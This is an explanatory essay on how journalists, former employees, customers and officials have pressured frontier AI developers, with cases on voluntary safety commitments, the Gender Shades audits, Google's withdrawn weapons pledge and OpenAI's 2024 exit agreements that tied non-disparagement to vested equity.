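# How Outside Pressure Has Changed the Conduct of Frontier AI Developers

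## Who presses AI developers from outside, and how

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Outsiders, including journalists, former employees, watchdog groups, courts, legislators and state officials, have at times got these companies to rewrite a contract, publish a document, change a product or accept a legal condition. At other times, the same kinds of pressure have led to little more than a statement.

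Definitions of a frontier AI developer vary. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines one as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer must also have had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue the year before. International agreements tend to use a threshold that moves with the technology, covering any AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day.

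### Promises in place of rules

For years no law specified how AI developers should test a model for dangerous abilities or when they should hold one back, so they wrote their own rules. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions, including California, had begun to make parts of it a legal requirement.

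A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with building a biological weapon, and what it will do when it finds them. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview of early frameworks, they include the conditions under which a developer would halt development or deployment. A model card, also called a system card, accompanies a particular model and reports how the developer tested it, what it can do and what risks the developer found. Outsiders can compare the two documents, and if the framework commits the developer to a test that the card doesn't report, the developer needs to explain why.

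Both documents build on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law enforces. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which the White House published in July 2023, seven companies made eight promises. They would have staff and outsiders attack their models to find faults, guard the models against theft, reward people who report flaws, label AI-made sound and images, share information about risks, and publish a safety report with every significant new model. They also promised to research harms to society and work on problems such as cancer. The promises applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

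The second set came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also agreed that in the extreme case it would not develop or deploy a model at all. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, welcomed the deal in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

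Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies that had signed by mid-2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The scorers counted only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024, so a company that scored zero may have kept its promise without publishing any proof. Outsiders trying to hold a developer to its word ordinarily face the same lack of evidence. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the design of the commitments, which included no way to monitor the promises or tell the public what had become of them. Outsiders also could not tell whether a company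 would have acted the same way without signing.

Governments have continued to ask for promises. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it. The signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), a deadline that outsiders can at least check.

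### What each outsider can do

If a developer's promise includes no penalty for breaking it, any penalty has to come from elsewhere. A lever is anything an outside party can give, withhold or impose that the developer cares about. Levers vary considerably in kind and strength.

Reporters can publish what they learn, which damages a company's reputation and may unsettle its staff or investors, but they cannot compel the company to answer. Former employees can tell a journalist, a legislature or a court what went on inside, and can often say which documents to ask for. Some developers have used contracts to keep people quiet, usually through a non-disparagement clause, which forbids a person to criticise the company. OpenAI's exit agreements tied such a clause to equity that staff had already earned.

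Public officials have stronger means of pressure. A state attorney general, the state's chief law officer, can withhold approval when a company needs it to restructure a charity's assets. A regulator can suspend a service in its territory, which hurts the developer immediately if the territory is large. Legislators can call hearings and, more slowly, change the law.

A litigant may lose the case and still put pressure on a developer, because a lawsuit in the United States usually gives each side the right to demand relevant records from the other. Emails that no reporter could get may become public this way. Customers can apply pressure without suing by taking their business elsewhere, and a big customer can set conditions for staying.

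Watchdog groups mostly hold none of these powers. They read the frameworks and model cards, identify what is missing, and report it to someone who can act. In nearly every case of outside pressure, knowledge and power are divided this way. The people who know what a company has done seldom have the power to stop it, and officials with that power often learn about it from the press.

### Tripartism: giving the outsider a formal place

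*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes to close that gap by giving outsiders both the knowledge and the power. The book covers business regulation in general, with cases from fields such as pollution, workplace safety and nursing homes.

Ayres and Braithwaite begin with a regulator and a firm that deal with each other repeatedly and can each cooperate or fight. Both do better when the regulator overlooks technical breaches and the firm in return cuts pollution in ways the rules don't require than when they are locked in litigation. Such cooperation grows where the same inspectors keep dealing with the same firms, but so do corruption and capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the firm it is supposed to police. The traditional remedy is to rotate the inspectors, but that also destroys the familiarity that useful cooperation depends on.

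They propose adding a third player, a public interest group, in an arrangement they call tripartism. The group would get all the information the regulator has, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same legal right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. It could then punish a firm that cheats and expose or overrule a regulator that allows the cheating.

Giving outside groups standing to sue makes capture more expensive. A firm that wants lax enforcement must win over the agency and all *N* groups with standing, since any one of them can go to court. If each costs *L* to win over, the total cost rises from *L* to (*N* + 1)*L*, while the gain from lax enforcement stays the same. For example, if winning over each body costs $1 million and lax enforcement is worth $3 million, the firm gains $2 million when it has to win over only the agency, but loses $1 million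 when it must also win over three watchdog groups. The real cost may be higher because some activists cannot be bought. The book gives the consumer advocate Ralph Nader as an example.

Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the groups can also be corrupted, and rely on competition to guard against it: members must be able to remove leaders who betray them, and rival groups must be ready to take a corrupted group's seat. The critique *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* considers this too trusting because interest groups exert influence in subtler and more varied ways than the book allows, so giving them regulatory powers may not serve the general welfare. The objection has force, particularly where a group depends on a few donors or on the industry for money and expertise.

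Rights alone would not be enough. Ayres and Braithwaite hold that tripartism fails where the weaker party lacks a power base and an information base, and they want the state to pay for technical and legal help. Their simplest example was workplace safety. An elected union representative walks round the plant with the inspector, gets a copy of the report, and can take enforcement action if the inspector declines to. The Australian state of Victoria had 14,000 such representatives and 200 government inspectors. But Ayres and Braithwaite called their argument purely theoretical, had not worked out the costs, and said it was not ready to put into practice without detailed study of each field.

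They also describe what happens to groups that are kept out, and their description fits AI rather well. A group that cannot see whether a firm is complying has reason to attack it either way, so the firm gains less by complying. Groups without real influence also tend to settle for symbolic victories, such as a law that is still unenforced ten years later, because their leaders have nothing else to show the members.

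Regulatory capture is a current concern in AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that regulators of advanced technology need expertise held largely by private companies, and that rules based on that expertise may favor the industry. Yet most of the outsiders who have pressed AI developers had none of the three rights. Under the Seoul commitments, a company need only explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders in judging its risks. California's statute requires large developers to publish and follow their frameworks, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records law.

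Often there was no specialised regulator for outside groups to hold to account. In *Responsive regulation and developing economics*, Braithwaite (2005) discusses a comparable situation in countries whose governments lack the capacity to regulate, and suggests that non-governmental groups and local social pressure can make up part of the shortfall. Outside pressure on AI developers has looked more like this than like the three-party model of 1992. People without standing have had to persuade others who had leverage over developers to use it.

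### From a fact to a change

When such improvised pressure works, it tends to follow four steps: a fact comes to light, someone with leverage over the company takes it up, the company responds, and someone checks the response.

For example, suppose that Northmere, an imaginary developer, promises in its safety framework that outside biologists will test every new model before release. It then releases a model and states in the model card that the tests took place. A contractor who helped run the tests knows that the biologists received an earlier, weaker version. She tells a reporter, who confirms it with two dated emails and publishes the story.

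The story embarrasses Northmere for a week, and the matter might have ended there. But a hospital chain that pays Northmere $40 million a year reads the story and writes that it will not renew its contract in the spring unless the biologists test the model the chain actually uses.

Northmere first responds by posting a statement about its commitment to safety and appointing an advisory council. This is a cosmetic response, one that addresses the criticism without changing what the company does. Six weeks later, the company pays for new tests on the released model, publishes the results, and accepts a term in the hospital contract that bars it from supplying any later model untested. This is a substantive response, a change in what the company does or is bound to do that requires some sacrifice and that outsiders can check.

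When the next model is released in the autumn, the reporter calls the biologists and asks which version they were given. They tell her it was the released version and that they have the file records to prove it.

The pressure on Northmere could have failed at any point. If the contractor had signed a non-disparagement clause with her savings at stake, she might have kept quiet. If no large customer had read the story, Northmere could have gone no further than the advisory council. If the reporter had moved to another beat by the autumn, the company could have gone back to testing old versions without anyone noticing. It is also possible that Northmere's engineers booked the second round of tests before the story ran, in which case the hospital's request did not cause them.

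## Testing whether pressure caused a change and whether the change is real

Outsiders usually see only a complaint and then a change, so they can easily take credit for something that would have happened anyway, as the reporter and the hospital chain might in Northmere's case. It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that pressure had no effect, since a company that gave way will often say it had planned the change all along.

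Each episode needs separate judgments about why the company changed and how substantial the change is. A company can respond to pressure with an empty gesture, or make a serious reform that nobody asked for.

### What counts as evidence of cause

The order of events is easiest to establish. A change that began before the pressure didn't come from it, and a dated purchase order would settle Northmere's case. But the date that matters is when the company learned of the pressure, which is usually before the public did. Reporters ask for comment before they publish, and lawyers tend to send letters before they sue. If a developer announces a reform the morning before a damaging article appears, the article may still be the cause.

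The fact that a change followed pressure proves little by itself, since AI developers change their products and policies all the time. Company emails, board minutes and messages to staff are better evidence because they can show what decision-makers were worried about at the time, and lawsuits sometimes make these records public. Public explanations are weaker evidence, because a company has an interest in presenting a concession as its own idea.

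A company may also have changed its conduct for reasons other than outside pressure. Perhaps a competitor had started offering the same thing and customers expected it, or the company had already planned the change. Perhaps something went wrong with a model, and the company would have fixed it without any publicity. Incidents are the hardest of these explanations to rule out because the accident and the outcry come at about the same time, so it's difficult to tell which one the company reacted to.

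It also helps to look at what similar companies did without outside pressure. If four other developers began testing their released models that same spring, though no reporter was investigating them, Northmere was probably following the industry. If none of them did, the story is much more likely to have been the cause. This comparison is difficult in frontier AI because there are only a handful of companies and they watch one another closely. A scandal at one may frighten the others into the same reform, which would make a real effect of pressure look like an industry trend.

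Sometimes pressure is only a partial cause. It may bring a planned reform forward by a year, or extend a reform from one product to all of them. In such cases, it is more useful to ask what would have been different without the pressure than to ask whether pressure caused the change.

### The facial-analysis audits

Few studies include a comparison with companies that nobody pressured, so one old study is worth going through in detail. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined what happened after researchers publicly named companies whose software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph worked badly for some groups of people. The software's error rates have no bearing on today's frontier models.

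In early 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit that publicly named the companies whose products it tested. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (a Chinese company that sells its software as Face++) on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products did very well on lighter-skinned men but were wrong between 21% and 35% of the time on darker-skinned women.

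Within seven months all three companies had released new versions. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through them and through software from two companies the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the smaller facial-recognition company Kairos.

| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, August 2018 |
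|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | No figure | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | No figure | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The three named companies cut their error rates on darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points and their overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. Amazon's software still misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women, roughly the same rate as IBM's and Megvii's before the audit.

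The order of events fits the idea that the audit caused the improvement, and so does Microsoft's own account. In a blog post after the audit, the company described how it had changed its training data and testing so that the software would work about equally well across skin tones.

But the design has several limitations. Raji and Buolamwini measured Amazon and Kairos only once, so we can't tell whether those two had also been improving, perhaps from an even worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru didn't choose their three companies at random, so the three may have differed from the others in ways that made them quicker to improve, or may already have had new versions on the way. Because the second audit reused the photographs from the first, a company could in principle have tuned its software to similar pictures without doing as well on others. The group comparison also hides a good deal of variation,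 since IBM's 17.0% after the audit was not so far from Kairos's 22.5%.

The audit was public, so Amazon and Kairos could read it too. If it prompted them to fix some of their own faults, the comparison understates the effect of publishing it.

Later writers have tended to leave out these reservations. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) presents Gender Shades as an audit that "led to fairer AI systems". The evidence doesn't fully support that claim, but the timing, Microsoft's account and the gap with Amazon make it likely that the audit caused at least part of the improvement.

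The auditors were also unusually well placed to check for changes, because anyone could buy access to the software, run the photographs, count the mistakes and repeat the test a few months later. Paying customers cannot test much of what outsiders now want to know about frontier developers, such as how well they guard their model weights. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, found that only some audits lead to the accountability their makers hoped for.

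### What counts as a real change

An error rate is a fairly clear result, but developers mostly respond to critics with something harder to judge, such as a new policy, a committee or a promise. It takes several tests to tell a substantive response from a cosmetic one. Northmere made one of each, so its advisory council and its contract with the hospital chain can illustrate the tests.

| Test | Advisory council | Term in the hospital contract |
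|---|---|---|
| How specific is it? | The council "advises on safety" and has no set tasks | Northmere may not supply the hospitals with any later model untested |
| Does it bind? | Northmere can dissolve the council whenever it likes | The hospital chain can sue or leave |
| What does it cost? | A few fees | New tests for every model, and possibly delays |
| Can an outsider verify it? | The council meets in private | The biologists can say which version they received |
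| How much of the demand does it meet? | None | All of what the hospitals asked, though other customers get no such guarantee |
| Does it last? | Nobody will know until attention has moved on | At least until the contract ends |

Whether a change binds a company depends mostly on who can undo it. If the company can reverse the change alone by editing a web page, the change is a statement of the company's current intentions. It is much firmer if a customer or a court has to agree to the reversal, or can penalise a breach.

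The cost of a change is a useful sign of how serious a company is about it. A developer gives up revenue when it delays a profitable model by two months, but not when it adopts a new slogan. However, a company can also spend a great deal on a measure that does no good.

Companies often respond to a demand by doing something related but different, which makes the original demand easy to forget. For example, a company may offer narrower terms to evaluators who ask for wide access to a model, and the offer will look generous to anyone who has forgotten the request. Some demands are unreasonable, and a company that meets half of one may have done the right thing. But its response should still be compared with what critics asked for, because otherwise the company sets the standard it is judged by.

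To judge whether a change lasts, an outsider has to check at least twice, once after the attention has faded and again when the company has a strong reason to reverse it. A promise to refuse a certain kind of customer, for example, is easy to keep until such a customer tries to buy.

### Decoupling, and the uses of good publicity

Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's policy and its practice decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in 1977, arguing that organisations adopt many of their formal rules and offices because outsiders expect them to, and because doing so brings respectability and support. Following these rules literally would often get in the way of the work, so the organisation keeps the rules, lets its staff carry on much as before, and avoids close inspection.

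In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue that organisations' failure to follow their own policies is only part of the problem. Organisations now face growing pressure to bring practice into line with policy, and many do what their policies require, but the required activity may have little to do with the policies' purpose.

A developer might announce a team to attack its models and look for faults, then never hire anyone. Meyer and Rowan described this kind of gap between policy and practice. Or the developer might hire the team, run every test and publish every score, but use tests that don't measure the danger people were worried about. It would have kept its word, but the public would be hardly any safer. An outsider with a checklist will notice that the team is missing, but probably won't notice that the tests measure the wrong thing.

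A gap of either kind doesn't prove bad faith. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes unintended. The reason for a gap affects what the remedy should be, but not whether the change is real, since a model that nobody tested is untested whether someone lied about it or forgot.

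Companies under pressure can also respond without changing the disputed practice, even on paper. *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013) studied 221 boycotts that activists in the United States called against publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. It counted the press releases in which each company advertised its good works, such as disaster relief or support for the arts, in the six months before the boycott began and the six months after.

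To estimate what would have happened without a boycott, they paired each of these companies with one that had not been boycotted but was similar in size, reputation and past publicity. They measured both groups before and after, whereas Raji and Buolamwini's study lacks before-and-after measurements for Amazon and Kairos. The average number of such releases rose from 2.42 to 3.37 among the boycotted companies and fell from 2.61 to about 2.4 among the others. After adjusting for how many press releases each company issued overall, a boycott raised the number of such releases by more than half.

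None of the press releases that followed a boycott mentioned the boycott. Companies issued more releases when newspapers covered the boycott more, and each additional article raised the rate by 12%. Companies that had issued such releases before also issued more, although highly regarded companies with a long record of such publicity reacted less, perhaps because they already felt safe. McDonnell and King found no significant change in the length of the releases, how likely they were to announce a donation, or the size of the donations.

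None of the 221 cases concerned a frontier AI developer, and press releases are only one kind of response. McDonnell and King did not measure whether the companies also gave up the practice that the activists objected to, and some may have. But the finding is a good reason to check whether a developer's announcement addresses the complaint that came before it. For example, a grant for AI in schools does not address a complaint about missing safety tests.

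### Google's weapons pledge

Google's dealings with the Pentagon are a good test of whether concessions last, because the company's staff won a real one and enough time has passed to see what happened to it.

In 2018 Google was the Pentagon's partner on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. Nolan recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that the leadership resisted at first, several employees resigned, and Google then decided not to renew the contract. That June it published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. According to Data Center Dynamics, these included technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international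 norms.

There is a strong case that pressure caused the change. The protest came first, and *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the US privacy group EPIC, traces the principles directly to the outcry over Maven. The pledge also set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft, so Google was not just following its industry.

The substance of Google's concessions was mixed from the start. Giving up the contract cost money, and anyone could check that Google had done it. The pledge was weaker because Google had published it on its own website and could change it alone. The phrase "principal purpose" also left room for a system that helps soldiers find targets but has other uses. The staff had asked for no warfare technology at all, but Google said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas.

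The pledge stood for more than six and a half years. Google removed it on 4 February 2025, a few weeks into Donald Trump's second presidency, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed out. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) compared the page with earlier screenshots and found that Google had removed the whole passage on applications it would not pursue. The new text refers instead to "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). Google defended the change in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI development.

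Google had been moving back towards military work for some time. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* lists a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract and the supply of Gemini, Google's main AI model, to three million Pentagon personnel. In April 2026, while Google was discussing a deal for classified work, more than 600 employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all such work (Quartz, 2026). According to SpaceWar, they argued that Google couldn't enforce any safeguards it negotiated, because Pentagon policy forbids outside bodies from imposing controls on its AI systems. Google went ahead with the deal that month. On 1 May, the Pentagon named it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

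*我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the BBC's interviews with Google staff, says the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, though not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google ruled out some uses in 2018, but the new terms permit them if someone judges the oversight to be appropriate. It is unclear whether Google has any say in that judgment. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto what the Pentagon did with its AI.

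Employee pressure had worked in 2018, but current and former employees told Fortune (2026) that it had since lost much of its force. The 2026 letter had hundreds of signatures, while the earlier one had thousands. Rivals had also taken similar work, with OpenAI signing its own contract in February, so a refusal would have harmed Google more and had less effect on the Pentagon. Only staff pressure had ever kept the pledge in place, and when that pressure weakened, no customer, court or regulator had a right to insist on the old wording.

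### Whether a cosmetic promise can bind its maker

Even empty promises may matter. A company that publishes a principle gives its critics something to quote, and it will look worse for breaking the principle than if it had never stated one. Outsiders have used AI developers' promises to publish safety documents against them in this way. McDonnell and King similarly argue that when a boycotted company keeps making displays of virtue, those displays can change its character.

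Some evidence suggests that a company's promises invite pressure. King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, used data on corporate boycotts to test whether a responsible image protects a company from activists. They found that it makes the company a more likely target, and they argue that a good reputation raises expectations and makes bad behaviour more noticeable. But a study of which companies activists boycott cannot show that the pressure then makes a company keep its promises.

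Google's pledge is a hard test of that further step. The pledge may well have restrained the company while it was in force. For years, anyone at Google who wanted a weapons contract would have had to explain why the published list didn't rule it out. Nobody outside the company can say how many contracts that prevented, if any. But when Google had a strong reason to abandon the pledge, it deleted the passage, and the immediate consequence was some bad press.

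Staff continued to hold the company to its stated values. One DeepMind employee told Fortune that a union might help the leadership stand up for principles it had endorsed for two decades. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, told the BBC that Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries had made her lose confidence that the company was true to those values. She resigned in October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped work in protest the day after Google announced the deal. Losing researchers hurts an AI laboratory, but it was not enough to make Google change the contract.

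Google has used the principles in its own defence, and principles loose enough to fit almost any contract help the company more than its critics. Turner, another researcher who resigned, writes in the July 2026 essay *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, insisted the principles "haven't changed". 王 reports that when the BBC asked about the military contracts in October, a Google spokesperson said the company reviews such deals for compliance with its AI principles.

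The counter-view is stronger when someone other than the company can enforce the promise, as California's attorney general now can with large developers' safety frameworks under Senate Bill 53. A framework that a developer wrote in 2024 in response to a summit may therefore have gained legal force that its drafters never expected. The developer can still rewrite it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

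## Leaked contracts and former employees' equity at OpenAI

In May 2024 OpenAI took less than a week to abandon contract terms that had kept former employees quiet for about five years. People leaving the company had to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Staff often expected most of their earnings to come from that equity, so refusing could cost them millions of dollars. Several of the contracts leaked, so outsiders can compare OpenAI executives' apologies with the terms those executives had signed.

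### Ten days in May

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI on Tuesday 14 May, Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and he and Leike led the team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Sutskever posted a warm farewell. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", then explained on Friday that he thought OpenAI had drifted away from a culture of safety.

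Former colleagues who might have explained more said almost nothing. Kelsey Piper of the US news site Vox reported the reason that same Friday, 17 May. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) described an exit agreement that barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

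Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, could talk about this because he had never signed. He had quit after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). He publicly confirmed that he had given up what would probably have become a huge sum by not signing.

OpenAI first replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. If that was true, Kokotajlo still owned the equity he believed he had given up. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

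On Saturday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted an apology, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that OpenAI was already changing the paperwork and that former employees worried about an old agreement could contact him.

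On 22 May, Vox published Piper's second report, which drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. The agreement that set up OpenAI's holding company for employee equity allowed it to cancel the units of anyone who left without signing a release. All three signatures on the agreement were Altman's, dated 10 April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. But he had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep any vested units.

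Altman's signature made his claim of ignorance much harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that he read every clause of a long legal document. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher by then at its rival Anthropic, later said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. The judge turned down the brief that the declaration accompanied.

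On 22 May, OpenAI went much further than Altman had on the 18th, promising to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones unless the clause was mutual. It messaged former employees on Thursday 23 May. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told them it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers, and also informed current staff.

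### How the contracts worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, held through the holding company Aestas, that gave them a share of any future profits. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant normally vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Employees who leave most companies keep whatever has vested, but those leaving OpenAI had to sign a general release of claims within 60 days, or the company would reduce their vested units to zero, backdated to the day they left.

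A general release is ordinarily a promise not to sue over anything that has already happened. The holding company's agreement asked only for that, though the release had to be in a form OpenAI accepted, so a leaver couldn't count on satisfying it with a simple waiver of her own. The document headed "General Release" that OpenAI (2024) sent to one departing employee contained a good deal more:

- The employee could not make disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way likely to harm its reputation. The ban had no end date.
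- She had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family.
- If she broke either promise, OpenAI could take back her equity and claim damages and legal costs.
- The offer lapsed after seven days, although the holding company's agreement allowed 60.

In return, she received only permission to keep her vested units. The release let her give information to government agencies and exercise rights that no contract can waive, but she gave up any money an agency might recover for her. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements.

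Even after a former employee signed, the holding company could buy her out at any time for the "fair market value" of her units. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that this phrase caused alarm because employees had to tell the tax authorities, when they received units, that the fair market value was $0. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required a repurchase at that price.

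OpenAI could also cancel the units of some people it removed from the holding company. The agreement limits this power to certain grounds, though Vox described it as covering anyone OpenAI dismissed. One of these grounds, a good-faith finding that a person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, is still very broad.

The power over sales was probably the most useful. Because OpenAI was private, its employees couldn't sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which approved investors buy units from staff. The holding company's manager decided when to hold one, at what price, and who could take part.

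### A leaver with $3 million at risk

Suppose an engineer named Marta receives a grant worth $4 million and leaves after three years. A quarter of it, $1 million, vests at the end of her first year. The other $3 million vests in 36 monthly instalments, and she receives 24 of them before she leaves, worth $2 million. She therefore owns $3 million in vested units, and the last $1 million lapses.

Marta thinks OpenAI tests its models carelessly and wants to write an essay about it. If she signs the release, she keeps the $3 million, but OpenAI can try to recover the money once she publishes the essay. If she doesn't sign, the holding company's agreement cancels her units after 60 days.

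Marta asks for another week so that a lawyer can read the documents. One real employee who made that request was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Vox reports that after another former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI sent new documents, replacing its warning that he would lose his units with a warning that he could not take part in any future tender offer. In Marta's case, Altman could truthfully say that nobody had taken her equity, but she would have $3 million on paper and no way to sell it without OpenAI's consent.

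Even if Marta signs and keeps quiet, she has to wait to sell all her equity. In at least two rounds, OpenAI let current employees sell up to $10 million each but limited former employees to $2 million. Marta could have sold everything at once while she was an employee, but now she can sell only $2 million in the first round. She must hold the last $1 million until the next round, perhaps a year later, and OpenAI decides whether she can take part.

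### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

The strongest pressure probably came from people who still worked at OpenAI. They held the same units on the same terms as former employees, and most of them would leave one day. Vox's sources described a firestorm inside the company after the first report. CNBC reported that in early June an employee who had just resigned tagged Altman on an internal channel and wrote that his trust in the leadership "has been completely broken". OpenAI couldn't easily ignore its employees, because six months earlier an uproar among staff and investors had helped get Altman reinstated after the board dismissed him.

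It also helped that OpenAI could fix the problem easily. The company said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so it did not have to spend any money to promise that it wouldn't. Nor did it have to delay a model or turn away a customer, as Google did when it let the Maven contract lapse. OpenAI gave up leverage over its critics, but that leverage was valuable only while few people knew about it.

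The signed documents explain OpenAI's second concession better than its first. Altman apologised before Vox published any contracts, but he offered former employees only individual help. On 22 May, when the second report came out, OpenAI promised to free them as a group. Piper had asked the company questions while preparing that report, so it knew that its executives' signatures were about to become public.

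Legal doubts about its exit terms had not been enough to make OpenAI change them. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". But the terms had been just as doubtful in 2019, and when a departing employee's lawyer challenged them, OpenAI responded with another threat. A contract that might fail in court can still silence someone who can't afford the lawsuit. The legal doubts probably mattered more after the leak, when OpenAI would have had to defend the terms in public.

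OpenAI said it had already started to fix the problem. This may be partly true of the paperwork for new leavers, since Kwon said the team had noticed the provision in about April. However, OpenAI was still enforcing the seven-day deadline that spring, and its spokesperson avoided the question when Piper first asked whether the policy had changed. In its statements before 22 May, OpenAI never promised to release everyone who had signed a standard agreement. Future leavers might have received milder terms that year anyway, but OpenAI very likely would not have released former employees without the reporting.

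### Who was free to speak afterwards

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the online forum LessWrong, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements with the company, and at first found only five who had publicly reported their release. It proposed that anyone who was free to speak should say so, which would make the silence of the others easier to interpret.

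The low count understated how many people OpenAI had released. In the discussion below the post, Piper wrote that she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received a release, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed earlier did not always get a message, but the company released them when they asked. One early employee said his message let him criticise OpenAI but not mention the old agreement, so he had to ask permission before telling anyone he had been released.

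Beth Barnes, who heads research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, pointed out that her release came by email, though the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides. A court might well hold OpenAI to a written promise that people had relied on, and Jacob Hilton, another former employee, thought that enforcing the old terms would look terrible for the company. Still, a new agreement signed by both sides would have been safer.

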